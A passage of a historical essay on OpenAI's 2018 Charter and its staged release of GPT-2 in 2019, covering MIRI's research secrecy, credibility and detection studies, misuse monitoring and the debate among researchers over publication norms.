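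Larks had a more immediate difficulty, because his job was to tell donors which organisations did good work. MIRI had published almost nothing new in 2018 and had budgeted about $4.8 million for 2019. He did not want donors to pressure researchers into revealing something dangerous, but he also did not think people should get money just because they said they were doing good things in secret. MIRI's researchers might have found nothing worth publishing, might enjoy believing that they had exciting secrets, or might even be doing something bad and not want to be caught.

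An invented example shows how much information a donor loses when a research group stops publishing. Suppose a donor is 60% confident that a group is productive. In a given year, a productive group has an 80% chance of publishing something impressive, and an unproductive one has a 10% chance. If the group publishes something impressive, the donor's confidence rises to 0.48/(0.48 + 0.04), or about 92%. If it doesn't, the donor's confidence falls to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.36), or 25%. But if the group has a policy of publishing nothing, productive and unproductive groups look the same from outside, so the donor's confidence stays at 60% however many years pass.

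Larks considered several solutions, but none satisfied him. Donors could support secret research by people with an impeccable and well-understood moral code, but he did not think the staff of MIRI or many other organisations met that standard. Employees might leak evidence of wrongdoing while keeping dangerous ideas to themselves. Large donors might read the secret work and vouch for it to everyone else, but if MIRI had such an arrangement, it had not disclosed it. Larks's own readers faced a milder version of the problem, because another organisation had told him things he could not disclose, which he said might have affected his conclusions about it.

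OpenAI would have the same problem if it published less, although it did not depend on small donors. It had something close to Larks's third solution, because Open Philanthropy's director had joined OpenAI's board when the funder made its grant. But a board seat doesn't necessarily give a donor the time or expertise to check unpublished research, or the freedom to tell outsiders about it.

### How far critics took the Charter as a concession

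None of these readers called the Charter a concession or dismissed it as rhetoric. The LessWrong reader who had once found OpenAI's goals dubious or confusing came closest to being a critic who had changed their mind, but was unsure whether OpenAI would keep its word. The June commenter had critics in mind but did not claim to be one.

Most of the people who had made the original objections are not among the readers who responded to the Charter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and was writing on LessWrong that spring, does not seem to have commented publicly on it in 2018. Soares did not mention it among his reasons for MIRI's secrecy. Alexander, Bostrom and Hoffman are also absent, and other people's approval does not show what they thought.

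These readers mainly welcomed the assist clause, which would require nothing of OpenAI until a rival came close to AGI. The publication clause was closer to what Alexander and Bostrom had wanted. The June commenter quoted it, and Larks gave it one neutral sentence.

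## What OpenAI withheld and released of GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI invoked the Charter's publication clause ten months after writing it. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), published on 14 February, announced a program that could write coherent English. OpenAI released a paper explaining how the program worked but said it would withhold the full version of the program.

### A program that predicts the next word

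GPT-2 is a language model, a program that predicts which word comes next in a text. OpenAI trained it on about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts that earned at least three points. In training, the model predicts the next word of a passage, and the training process slightly adjusts the model's weights, or parameters, to make the right word more likely. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as OpenAI's first GPT model. To write text, it gives every possible next word a probability, picks one of the likelier words, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

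For one of the published samples, OpenAI gave GPT-2 two sentences about scientists who discover English-speaking unicorns in a valley in the Andes. GPT-2 continued with several paragraphs in the style of a news report, in which it invented an evolutionary biologist called Jorge Pérez from the University of La Paz and gave the unicorns four horns. The text stayed on its subject for much longer than people expected of a computer, and the invented details suited the setting.

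OpenAI had chosen the samples by hand and said that a good one took a few tries. About half the attempts were reasonable on subjects that were common on the web, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, but results on technical subjects could be poor. GPT-2 repeated itself, changed topic abruptly and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI had not trained it to answer questions, summarise or translate, but it could do all three to some extent, though less well than specialised systems.

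The size of the advance depends on the measure. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, concluded that the quality of GPT-2's writing was new but its basic methods were not. Researchers often score language models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so a lower score is better. GPT-2 lowered the record from 39.1 to 18.3 on one collection of Wikipedia articles, but only from 18.3 to 17.5 on a larger one. The second result looked like another small step in a field that advances by small steps, though GPT-2's story about unicorns might still have alarmed readers.

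### What OpenAI published and what it kept

In February OpenAI published:

- the announcement, with samples
- a technical paper describing how it had built and tested the model
- the weights of a much smaller version
- code for generating text with that version.

It withheld:

- the weights of the full model and of two versions in between
- the dataset
- the training code.

OpenAI released the small model under a standard open-source licence, to which it added a request that people use GPT-2 responsibly and label what they made with it. Shevlane doubted that the request created an enforceable duty, and a member of OpenAI's policy team told him that licences could not in practice be enforced worldwide.

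OpenAI released the larger versions over the next nine months. The table shows the parameter counts it used from August onwards. In February it had said the smallest model had 117 million parameters, and it first gave the middle two as 345 million and 762 million.

| 2019 | Parameters in the released model | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The paper and code for generating text |
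| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four models, part of the dataset, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the release, a template for sharing models with other organisations |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector, an updated report |

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on 5 November 2019, the same day The Next Web published *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?*

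In November OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its "original staged release plan", but in February it had announced no plan to release anything further, only that it would discuss its strategy publicly again in six months. OpenAI first used the term "staged release" in its May update, explaining that releasing a family of models gradually would give people time to study each one and discuss its effects before the next. OpenAI may have intended this all along, but a reader of the February announcement could reasonably have thought that the full model would stay private.

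### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI named four ways in which people might misuse the model: writing misleading news articles, impersonating others online, automating abusive or fake posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing. People could already produce all of this content by hand, but OpenAI worried that GPT-2 would make it cheaper.

OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It did not claim to know that the danger was great. It was more confident that AI researchers would eventually have to settle their publication norms, as people in biotechnology and computer security had long been trying to do. It quoted the Charter's publication clause and said that GPT-2 might be the beginning of the concerns it had predicted there.

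OpenAI also expected other researchers to be able to reproduce the model, but it thought that withholding it would limit how many organisations could do so at first and give everyone else more time to discuss the consequences. By May it thought that many groups could already train something like the 355-million-parameter version, and it gave this as one reason for releasing it.

These reasons differed from the AI-risk critics' earlier worries. Alexander had feared carelessness more than malice, but OpenAI said it was worried about malicious people using GPT-2 for what it did well. OpenAI did not suggest that the program might pursue aims of its own, and nothing in the published samples gave reason to think it might. The Charter had mentioned both safety and security, so OpenAI could justifiably cite it for either kind of danger.

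OpenAI's choice of what to withhold suited the danger it had named. A spammer with no knowledge of AI could have used a finished model straight away, but could not have done much with a technical paper. A rival laboratory could read the paper, collect its own web pages and pay for the computing, which Shevlane put at roughly $25,000 to $50,000. Without OpenAI's code and data, it would have had to do some extra work. Because OpenAI published the method, withholding the rest did little to preserve the kind of lead that Bostrom had wanted a careful developer to keep.

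OpenAI said it did not go further because the techniques behind GPT-2 were central to AI research, so nobody could control such research without slowing AI progress as a whole. OpenAI saw this as a difficulty, but a critic who feared race dynamics might have seen it as an argument for slowing down.

OpenAI disclosed more than its Charter required. The publication clause would have allowed it to say nothing about GPT-2, but it listed what it was withholding, gave its reasons and invited people to disagree, which many did.

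### How OpenAI's staff reached the decision

The idea of withholding a model was older than GPT-2. In February 2018, OpenAI staff and a group of academics, mostly from Oxford and Cambridge, published a report on the malicious use of AI. They asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or abandon publication for security reasons, but left the question open. One co-author, who worked at OpenAI, told Shevlane that on publication norms "talk is cheap" and that doing something was harder.

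Shevlane's fullest account of what followed comes from a senior OpenAI member he calls Cameron. During 2018, while the model was in development, people throughout the laboratory experimented with it and began to ask whether they had made "deep fakes for text". Many were worried and most were confused, including Cameron. Some said that OpenAI shouldn't release it before the American midterm elections that November. Another OpenAI interviewee recalled that misinformation was spreading on Facebook at the time, and that the model readily wrote stories about things that had never happened.

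The model improved as training continued. Around December or January, Cameron was in an airport using it to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and about the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and was startled by how good it had become. Cameron posted samples for colleagues and noted how many tries each had taken, so that nobody would mistake a lucky result for a typical one. The colleagues became much more worried.

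OpenAI withheld the model partly because of concerns about misuse, but Cameron said that doing so was also "a symbolic thing", a chance to take a stance and depart from what laboratories normally did. Robin, a member of the policy team, agreed that it was somewhat symbolic. AI was advancing quickly, and Cameron thought that if researchers did not start changing their habits while it looked like a joke, they would not be ready in five years, when it would matter. OpenAI had partly said this in public when it called the release an experiment in publication norms.

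The third motive was to shape the discussion before Google could release similar models. On 29 January 2019, sixteen days before OpenAI's announcement, Google researchers published a post about a related system and listed writing realistic long articles among its exciting applications. Cameron and others at OpenAI read the post and concluded that Google was about to release such models in the ordinary way. Shevlane adds that withholding GPT-2 could work only if OpenAI was first, because otherwise anyone could have obtained the same capability elsewhere.

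Cameron was speaking at least a year later, when the argument about GPT-2 was well known, and may have remembered the reasoning as tidier than it was. But the account is not especially flattering to OpenAI, which makes it easier to believe. It also affects how to judge the decision. If OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 only to prevent misuse, proof that the model was harmless would show that the decision was a mistake. If OpenAI also wanted to practise for more dangerous systems, the decision could have been sensible even with a harmless model. The test of the practice would then be whether other laboratories learned anything from it.

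### Who could study the larger models

OpenAI did most of its research after announcing GPT-2. In April 2019 a colleague on the policy team alarmed Cameron by pointing out that they had nowhere near enough research to make good decisions about the larger models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long survey of large AI models, describes the purpose of the staged release as allowing time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adjust.

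By August OpenAI had four outside partners studying GPT-2. Cornell University was studying whether readers believed its text, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute was studying how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon was examining bias in the model, and the University of Texas at Austin was studying how to detect its text. Everyone else could use only the versions already public.

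*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the whole process, summarised the contract. A partner could use the model only for approved research and had to report to OpenAI every four weeks. It had to submit any manuscript to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher, and OpenAI could refuse permission to publish only on safety grounds. Only the partner's liability was unlimited. These terms would have let OpenAI stop a partner from publishing instructions for misuse. They also meant that OpenAI chose who would examine its product and that it read the results before publication.

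Limiting the number of partners reduced the risk of a leak or a hack, and a leak would end a staged release at once. This happened to the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. Its developer had first offered it only through a hosted service, but its weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

Shevlane thought the drawbacks of this caution outweighed its benefits. Far more people outside the laboratory than inside it were capable of studying the model, and some who were refused proper access built their own versions. OpenAI itself chose who got early access to GPT-2. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggests leaving that decision to a neutral board, which might have helped, since testers would have less reason to fear losing access over an unflattering result.

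### Whether people believed the text

The Cornell partners, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, first tested GPT-2 news stories that a person had selected from a larger batch, as a propagandist probably would. In one group of readers, 72% judged these stories credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI reported this in August, along with a similar finding by other researchers, and said such results made it more cautious about releasing language models. It released the 774-million-parameter version in the same post.

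Their second study no longer had a person select the stories. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all continuing the first sentence of one *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray text such as advertisements. For each model, 200 people recruited online read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the three ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

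The mean scores were 6.07 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the two smaller models was statistically significant. The difference between the 774-million model and the full one was not, although Kreps and McCain expected it would be with more respondents. Many readers said they couldn't follow the logic of a story, and one complained about a text in which the United States and North Korea had fought two long nuclear wars. Some suspected fake news, but none said they thought a machine had written the text they read.

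OpenAI took the small difference between the 774-million and 1.5-billion-parameter models as a reason to release the larger one, since readers would find its stories only slightly more credible than those anyone could already produce. That is a fair argument about the last step, but about three-quarters of the improvement from 355 million to 1.5 billion parameters had come with the 774-million model, which OpenAI had released in August. Comparing each model only with the one before it makes every step look modest and does little to show whether the whole series was safe to publish.

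The averages also obscure the highest-scoring stories. Nineteen of the 200 readers gave the full model a perfect score, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter model. The most convincing stories matter more than the average to someone who can generate thousands and choose which to use. The second study used only one news topic. Every respondent read a machine-written story, so the study does not show how the same people would have rated a real article. Readers who found a story credible did not necessarily change their minds about anything.

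### Whether anyone could detect it

Solaiman and colleagues first tested a simple detector based on how often words and pairs of words occur. Half the test passages were real, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. When GPT-2 could choose any word, the detector was right 88% of the time for the smallest version and 74% for the largest. When GPT-2 had to choose from the 40 most likely words, which makes the text more predictable, the detector was right 97% and 93% of the time, respectively.

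By November OpenAI had a better detector, built on a different language model, which was right about 95% of the time on text from the full GPT-2. OpenAI judged this too low for the detector to work alone. In August it had estimated that a working system might need 99.9% or more. To see why, suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts on a website are machine-written, and that a detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It catches 95 machine-written posts but also flags 495 human ones, so about five out of six flagged posts are human-written. At 99.9% it flags about 10 human posts, which is roughly one in eleven of the posts it flags.

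Detection would often be harder in practice than in the laboratory. Accuracy reached 90% only for passages of about 70 words, longer than many social media posts. When OpenAI trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews and used the original model to detect the new model's output, accuracy fell to 76%.

The difficulty of detecting GPT-2's text could support either side of the argument about withholding. If people can't reliably recognise the text, releasing a program that writes it is more dangerous. But detectors trained on the smaller models did worse on text from larger ones, so researchers who wanted to defend against the full model needed its output. OpenAI partly solved this problem in May by publishing about 250,000 samples from each of the four models for each of two ways of generating text. Researchers could then study the larger models' output without OpenAI releasing those models, but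 they still could not produce text in new styles or test the effects of further training.

### What extremists could do with it

To test the further training, Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie at the Middlebury Institute assembled four collections of extremist writing: manifestos by white supremacist killers, speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, Marxist-Leninist works, and anarchist texts. They trained a separate copy of GPT-2 on each collection and generated about 50 passages from each copy, all starting from the same neutral phrase about the greatest danger facing the world.

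The copies quickly picked up the vocabulary of their sources. The researchers could not measure ideology directly, so they compared the most distinctive words in each set of passages and tested whether a program could sort the passages into the four ideologies. It largely could. The copies sometimes strayed from their ideology. The white supremacist copy, for example, attacked Christianity for several lines, apparently because one of the manifestos had set out its opponents' arguments to rebut them.

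They also ran a small test with an existing detector, which recognised far fewer of these passages than of ordinary GPT-2 text. But it almost never flagged human writing, so if it flagged even one or two per cent of the posts from a particular network, investigators would have good reason to suspect that a language model was involved.

Further training requires the weights, so withholding them could hinder this kind of misuse. The study shows that a capable person could have made GPT-2 imitate extremist propaganda, but not that the imitation would recruit anybody or that extremists, who already had plenty of propaganda, would bother to produce it. The researchers were still planning to test whether experts and ordinary readers could tell the fakes from the originals.

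### The search for misuse

OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 on public forums, including anonymous ones where people had organised hate campaigns or spread disinformation. Solaiman and colleagues divided potential misusers into three groups: amateurs, programmers who could build something like a spam tool, and skilled, well-funded organisations such as those working for states.

Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse, a few of whom openly planned it, but no direct misuse and no sharing of clearly malicious code. The people involved seemed to understand little about machine learning, and by mid-May they were discussing misuse less. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage of the February announcement, so OpenAI's warning had drawn some attention to the uses it feared. They concluded that the danger from the two less skilled groups was not as immediate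 as they had thought.

OpenAI knew little about the third group, states and sophisticated criminals. They do not usually discuss their plans on public forums, and OpenAI said it could not devote significant resources to following them. It knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but not necessarily for what purpose.

The search for misuse also provides little evidence about whether OpenAI had needed to withhold the full model. Nearly everyone OpenAI was watching could use only the smaller versions, so it would probably have found no misuse of the full model even if that model was dangerous. The results are somewhat more informative about the versions that people could download, but the 774-million-parameter model had been public for only eleven weeks when OpenAI released the full one. Solaiman and colleagues themselves noted that building such tools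 into a working malicious operation takes time.

### Why OpenAI released the full model

OpenAI said in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had also seen many beneficial uses, including programs that helped people write prose and code. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat and that determined people could build language models without its help.

By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and by November other organisations had released models of about the same size. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that secrecy no longer worked as protection, since OpenAI had described the model and released smaller versions of it. OpenAI said publicly that it was completing the staged release to give other developers a full example to learn from, but Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the release of similar models had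 contributed to the decision. Shevlane estimated that the policy had kept a model like the full GPT-2 away from malicious users for about four to seven months.

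## Who praised and who attacked the withholding of GPT-2

OpenAI had invited disagreement with its decision about GPT-2, and AI researchers began to object within hours. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, later reported that many machine-learning researchers had seen the decision as a deliberate effort to create hype and thought it damaged academic openness. People who worked on AI policy were largely positive, even if this particular model was not especially risky. The few AI-risk writers who mentioned the decision were mostly favourable or reserved. The people who called OpenAI's caution a show in 2019 were therefore mainly openness advocates who wanted OpenAI to release more.

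Some critics responded with jokes. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, pointed out on Twitter that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator* reprinted his tweet and another, addressed to Clark, from someone who had "read the charter and all" but had not expected OpenAI to close off its research already. That person suggested the name AIGatekeeper. The law professor Rebecca Crootof reported in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019) that others proposed "ClosedAI".

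### How big an advance it was

Jeremy Howard co-founded the research group fast.ai and helped develop some of the methods behind models like GPT-2. A day after the announcement, he wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that most academics who worked on language were hostile. They claimed that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI's only possible reason for withholding it was to make the press think otherwise.

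Howard agreed that GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of a model the same team had published months before, but every layperson he had spoken to was amazed by it. He also thought the hard part of developing a technology is usually showing that something is possible, which OpenAI had just done.

Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, argued in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that OpenAI had made the model look better than it was. The article appeared in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, where Zhang was an editor. He noted that OpenAI had hand-picked both the opening sentences about unicorns and the best continuation, and that nonsense is harder to notice when the subject is already nonsensical. GPT-2's story still contained a visible contradiction, since the scientists named the unicorns after their "distinctive horn" but the animals had four horns. Zhang concluded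 that no malicious person could directly misuse any of the samples.

Zhang's evidence soon weakened when Alec Radford, one of GPT-2's creators, pointed out that Zhang had linked to the wrong page of unselected samples. Zhang added a correction saying that the correct samples were much closer in quality to the chosen stories. Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University who had worked on programs that hold conversations, also defended the presentation in *OpenAI’s GPT-2*. He wanted to know how many opening passages OpenAI had tried, but he noted that it had published hundreds of raw samples and the number of attempts behind each selected one, which few researchers did. Later that year, Kreps and McCain tested selected GPT-2 news stories on readers, and most readers in one group found them credible.

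Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied to Zhang in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He pointed to LAMBADA, a test in which a program has to predict a word that depends on a long passage before it. OpenAI reported a perplexity of 8.6 for GPT-2, compared with 99 for the previous best program and between 1 and 2 for people (lower is better). But on one standard collection of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 had barely beaten the record. Academics who found the model unremarkable and laypeople who found it astonishing could therefore both be right about what they had seen.

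### Whether readers would learn to be sceptical

Zhang also made an argument that would apply even to a much better model. He divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as engineered viruses, and deceptive ones, such as faked video. He argued that governments have to restrict access to destructive technology, because knowing about a virus doesn't protect anyone from it. But in his view a deceptive technology loses most of its power once the public knows what it can do, so the best defence is to publicize it as widely as possible.

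Zhang's example was the doctored photograph. Stalin erased his enemies from historical pictures when few people knew they could be altered. When Photoshop appeared in 1988, people worried about abuse, but thirty years later nearly everyone knew about it, and Zhang thought it was useful mainly for pranks and short-lived publicity stunts.

Zelikman answered that photographs usually support a claim made in words. People tell one another almost everything in words, so they can't treat all text as they treat a suspicious picture. He also worried less about single lies than about astroturfing, the faking of popular support. Somebody had flooded an American regulator with fake comments in favour of ending net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. Those comments could be identified as fake because their wording was almost the same, but GPT-2 could have worded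 each one differently.

This is a good reply, because astroturfing can work on people who doubt any particular comment. They may still form an impression of how many others hold a view, and Lowe noted that such impressions influence people even when the view makes no sense. Zelikman went through the ways in which readers might adapt and found problems with each of them:

- Websites could verify every user, but this would threaten anonymity, and people could sell verified accounts.
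- People could believe only those whom their friends trust, but they would end up in echo chambers, and a friend's friend may not deserve trust.
- Writers could make their posts longer and more complicated than a program could manage. Few people want to write an essay whenever they comment on something, and the programs would improve.

Zhang's argument is also a stronger case for announcing a capability than for releasing the model. OpenAI had told the public what GPT-2 could do, and newspapers had repeated it. Zhang thought people learned more from things made with open models, such as a popular website that displayed AI-generated faces. But people could get some of that experience without the full GPT-2. In its August update, OpenAI mentioned Adam King's website, TalktoTransformer.com, where anyone could try the versions OpenAI had already released.

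### Reporters before researchers

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to how OpenAI had withheld the model but took no position on whether it should have. A few journalists had been able to use the full model before the announcement, while academics could not use it at all. The Guardian ran a headline with the phrase "brace for the robot apocalypse", and Wired ran one describing the program as too dangerous to make public. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later called such headlines overwrought, although she was impressed by the model.

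EFF pointed out that OpenAI had published only a short list of possible misuses, with nothing resembling a rigorous risk assessment. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell how alarming the model was. EFF thought OpenAI should at least have brought journalists together with experts from inside and outside AI research.

Clark had explained the press strategy on the day of the announcement, in an interview that the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours published in March as *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*. He compared OpenAI to a company whose lawn mower sometimes drips oil on the grass. Most manufacturers would not open their publicity with the leak, but OpenAI opened with GPT-2's possible harms because its staff knew that journalists thought technology's harms got too little coverage, and hoped for a better discussion. His colleague Amanda Askell said that they were being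 honest about what they were withholding and why, so that people who disagreed could at least see the reasoning.

These explanations came before the backlash and do not answer EFF's complaint. OpenAI described its reasoning openly, but for months outsiders could not measure the danger themselves and had to trust OpenAI's assessment. The press also left out most of OpenAI's qualifications. OpenAI had written that it was not sure the decision was right, and The Next Web reported that its representatives were more worried about text generators in general than about GPT-2. The Next Web's reporter thought the general worry and GPT-2 were separate stories and that OpenAI should not have given them to the media as one.

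### What withholding cost other researchers

Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, was among OpenAI's harshest critics. She told The Verge, in an article that also appeared as The Lowdown Blog's *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing* (2019), that the decision to withhold GPT-2 put academics "at a big disadvantage". Models like GPT-2 need expensive computing and large datasets, so if rich laboratories withhold their results, everyone else has less to work with. Later in February, she and other critics debated the decision with OpenAI's representatives on a live panel, TWIML's *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model* (2019).

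EFF cited BERT, another language model, to show what researchers stood to lose. Google had released all of BERT less than half a year earlier, and other researchers had already built a great deal on it. Zhang added that open code lets people check surprising claims. He didn't doubt OpenAI's results, but he said OpenAI had earned this trust with earlier open work, and that less honest laboratories could exploit a custom of withholding evidence.

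The objection that withholding GPT-2 hindered defensive research was more awkward for OpenAI, which had justified the decision on safety grounds. EFF argued that outsiders could not study the risks OpenAI had listed or look for ways to reduce them. Howard thought the only practical defence against machine-written disinformation was to use the same tools to detect and counter it, and that a large community would do this better than a few specialists.

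Zelikman proposed giving the model to some non-profit institutions under contract, for specific research. OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement with its four partners, and Crootof thought this reduced one problem with closed publication, its tendency to favour large institutions over small ones. But the arrangement still left out most researchers. Nick Cammarata, an OpenAI researcher who thought the organisation had acted responsibly so far, was sad about the tinkerers who might have built new applications or companies with GPT-2.

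EFF also feared that the norm of openness would weaken. Companies already have commercial reasons to hide their data and code, and the expectation that everyone publishes helps counter them. If a respected laboratory stopped publishing, EFF warned, the field might come to resemble "an arms race between corporate giants". Bostrom had worried about racing for nearly the opposite reason, because rivals who share everything stay level and none can slow down without falling behind. Both could be right, but secrecy can make companies more suspicious and competitive whether or not the leader uses its extra time for safety.

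### Who could afford to rebuild it

Howard estimated that training a copy of GPT-2 would cost about $100,000. OpenAI had trained its previous model on 8 graphics processors for a month. The new one had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed that a month's training would take 80 processors. Amazon rented servers with 8 processors for $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so ten would cost roughly $50,000. He doubled this to allow for mistakes. Somebody who could wait ten months might instead buy the equipment for about $20,000.

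Howard thought the most likely serious misuse was a government interfering in a foreign election, and such a government can easily spend $100,000 to copy GPT-2. A small organisation that wants to study or resist such a campaign may not have the money, so the cost excluded defenders more reliably than the most dangerous attackers. Sam Bowman of New York University told Axios that the decision felt like a "worst-of-both-worlds compromise", since it slowed down researchers without making anyone safer in the long term.

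Zelikman conceded most of this. He wrote that large corporations and governments could pay for their own version, and that somebody would probably put a copy online within months. He still thought the delay was useful because it gave legislators time to respond. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, OpenAI said it had sounded the alarm precisely because others could copy the model cheaply. That is a good reason to warn people, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI also needed to withhold the model. The case for withholding depends on whether it stops people who could not have built a copy themselves, such as ordinary spammers, and on whether others use the delay to prepare.

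Howard and EFF disagreed about the delay. OpenAI had called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a computer security term for telling a program's maker about a flaw privately and publishing the details once the maker has had time to fix it. Howard thought a similar pause would be useful for AI, because people rarely prepare for a danger until they have seen it. EFF replied that no company could fix society's vulnerability to fake text, and that OpenAI had set no date for disclosure. EFF thought the risk would grow while powerful institutions built their own copies and the public remained ignorant. Zhang accepted that a short delay might be wise for an especially dangerous model, but wanted OpenAI to commit to a date.

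EFF was right that the comparison was loose, but it went too far in saying that no delay could help. OpenAI used the nine months to improve its detector and to publish text from the larger models so that others could work on detection too. Setting a release date would have answered much of the criticism, but it would also have committed OpenAI to releasing the model whatever its partners found.

Howard ended without an answer on whether OpenAI should release the model, since both outcomes sounded bad to him. He thought that if OpenAI released it, people would misuse it sooner, and if it didn't, there would be fewer defences and less understanding.

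### Practising before a dangerous case

People in AI policy could accept nearly all the criticisms of this particular decision and still approve of it. They thought researchers would one day build something they should not publish, and would handle it badly if they had never discussed how to decide what to withhold. Miles Brundage, one of Clark's colleagues on OpenAI's policy team, told 80,000 Hours that laboratories had withheld results before, but that OpenAI was the first to explicitly give misuse as the reason in order to start a debate and establish a norm.

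Lowe found this persuasive. One researcher had remarked that DeepMind could have made a similar fuss about WaveNet, its program for imitating human speech, and had acted more responsibly by not doing so. Lowe thought the opposite. Some companies did review their research before release, but outsiders didn't know what standards they used. He suggested that researchers discuss the question at a major conference and draw up a safety checklist for publication.

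In early March, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, an industry and research association, held a dinner that Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley described in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research*. The guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company and debated whether it should publish a piece of research.

By October, Crootof could list several developers who had shown similar caution. Hugging Face had limited its release of a chatbot and explained how people might misuse it. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute had withheld the largest version of Grover, a model like GPT-2, partly because of OpenAI's argument. AI21 Labs had released a model no larger than those already public. A student, Connor Leahy, had copied the full GPT-2 and then decided not to release it.

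This is fair evidence that OpenAI influenced other people, though it doesn't show that they were right to follow. EFF objected that OpenAI had acted alone and should first have consulted a wider group. But there was no agreed process to follow. Stephen Merity, a machine-learning researcher, said at the time that the field had no consensus on responsible disclosure. CSET thought that no firm norms had emerged in 2019 either, but regarded the discussion as a step in the right direction.

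Crootof was more interested in a general rule for publishing research than in GPT-2. Researchers can publish later but can't take back what they have published, which favours caution when nobody knows how much harm a release would do. Taken too far, this reasoning would stop people publishing almost anything. She therefore wanted researchers to consider how likely and lasting a harm would be, who would suffer it, and what good they would give up by not publishing. She also wanted them to consider accidents and wider social effects, since OpenAI had concentrated on deliberate misuse and bias.

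Supporters of practising on a fairly harmless model said little about the risk that people would remember GPT-2 as a false alarm and ignore a later warning that deserved attention. The Next Web already said that coverage of such warnings hurt research and gave politicians a distorted picture of AI. But if laboratories waited for a really dangerous model, they would be practising for the first time when a mistake could not be undone.

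### What AI-risk writers noticed

Shah wrote in his Alignment Newsletter that the decision was unusual for research "but in accordance with its charter". He said people had been arguing about it on Twitter for days, but he had not followed the argument closely enough to summarise it. He had been very excited by the Charter ten months earlier, but he neither praised nor criticised OpenAI for acting on it.

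Shah was more interested in what GPT-2 could do. He was surprised that OpenAI had got so much from roughly ten times as much data and a model ten times as large. To predict the next word in all kinds of text, a program has to become good at many tasks, including translation and answering questions. He thought the results strongly supported the idea that this kind of training, with enough computing power and varied data, could lead to generally capable AI.

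He referred his readers to Alexander for a fuller version of the argument. According to the blog Interweave Consulting (2019), Alexander wrote a series of posts presenting GPT-2 as a significant step towards AGI, on the theory that all intelligence is prediction. Alexander did not think the program was very clever yet. The blog (Roughly) Daily quoted him as writing that a brain running at 5% capacity was about as good as the best AI of 2019.

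If Shah and Alexander were right, OpenAI withheld the weights in February 2019 but announced the more important discovery, that a familiar design became much more capable when OpenAI made it larger. Alexander's Dr. Good had similarly posted his principles online. Rival laboratories could learn from the announcement, without the weights, that they should build bigger models, which fits Howard's remark that the hard part is showing that something can be done.

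The same issue of Shah's newsletter recommended an essay by Remco Zwetsloot and a co-author on three kinds of risk from AI: misuse, accidents and structural risks. In the last kind, competition pushes even well-meaning people into dangerous choices. The AI-risk critics had mainly feared accidents and racing, and withholding GPT-2 did little about either. They could still welcome the decision as a sign that OpenAI was willing to hold something back.

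Brundage gave another reason to care about the withholding of GPT-2. He told 80,000 Hours that people exaggerated the difference between short-term and long-term problems in AI, as he had himself. Both would probably involve the same laboratories and perhaps the same policies, including publication norms. On this view, a laboratory that withholds a tool for writing fake news also learns how to withhold something more dangerous.

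The best-known AI-risk critics are again hard to find in the debate. Yudkowsky does not seem to have commented publicly on the withholding, and the main 2019 essays for and against it quote no opinion of it from MIRI's staff or Bostrom. Crootof quoted Bostrom, but only his older list of what a project can be open about. MIRI had made most of its own research private twelve weeks before OpenAI's announcement, so its staff had no obvious reason to object. LessWrong readers had some fun with GPT-2. According to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a post on the forum, an account running GPT-2 began commenting there on 1 April. Its makers had trained the model on everything people had written on the site, and the account was warned and then banned.

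### A precaution and a publicity campaign

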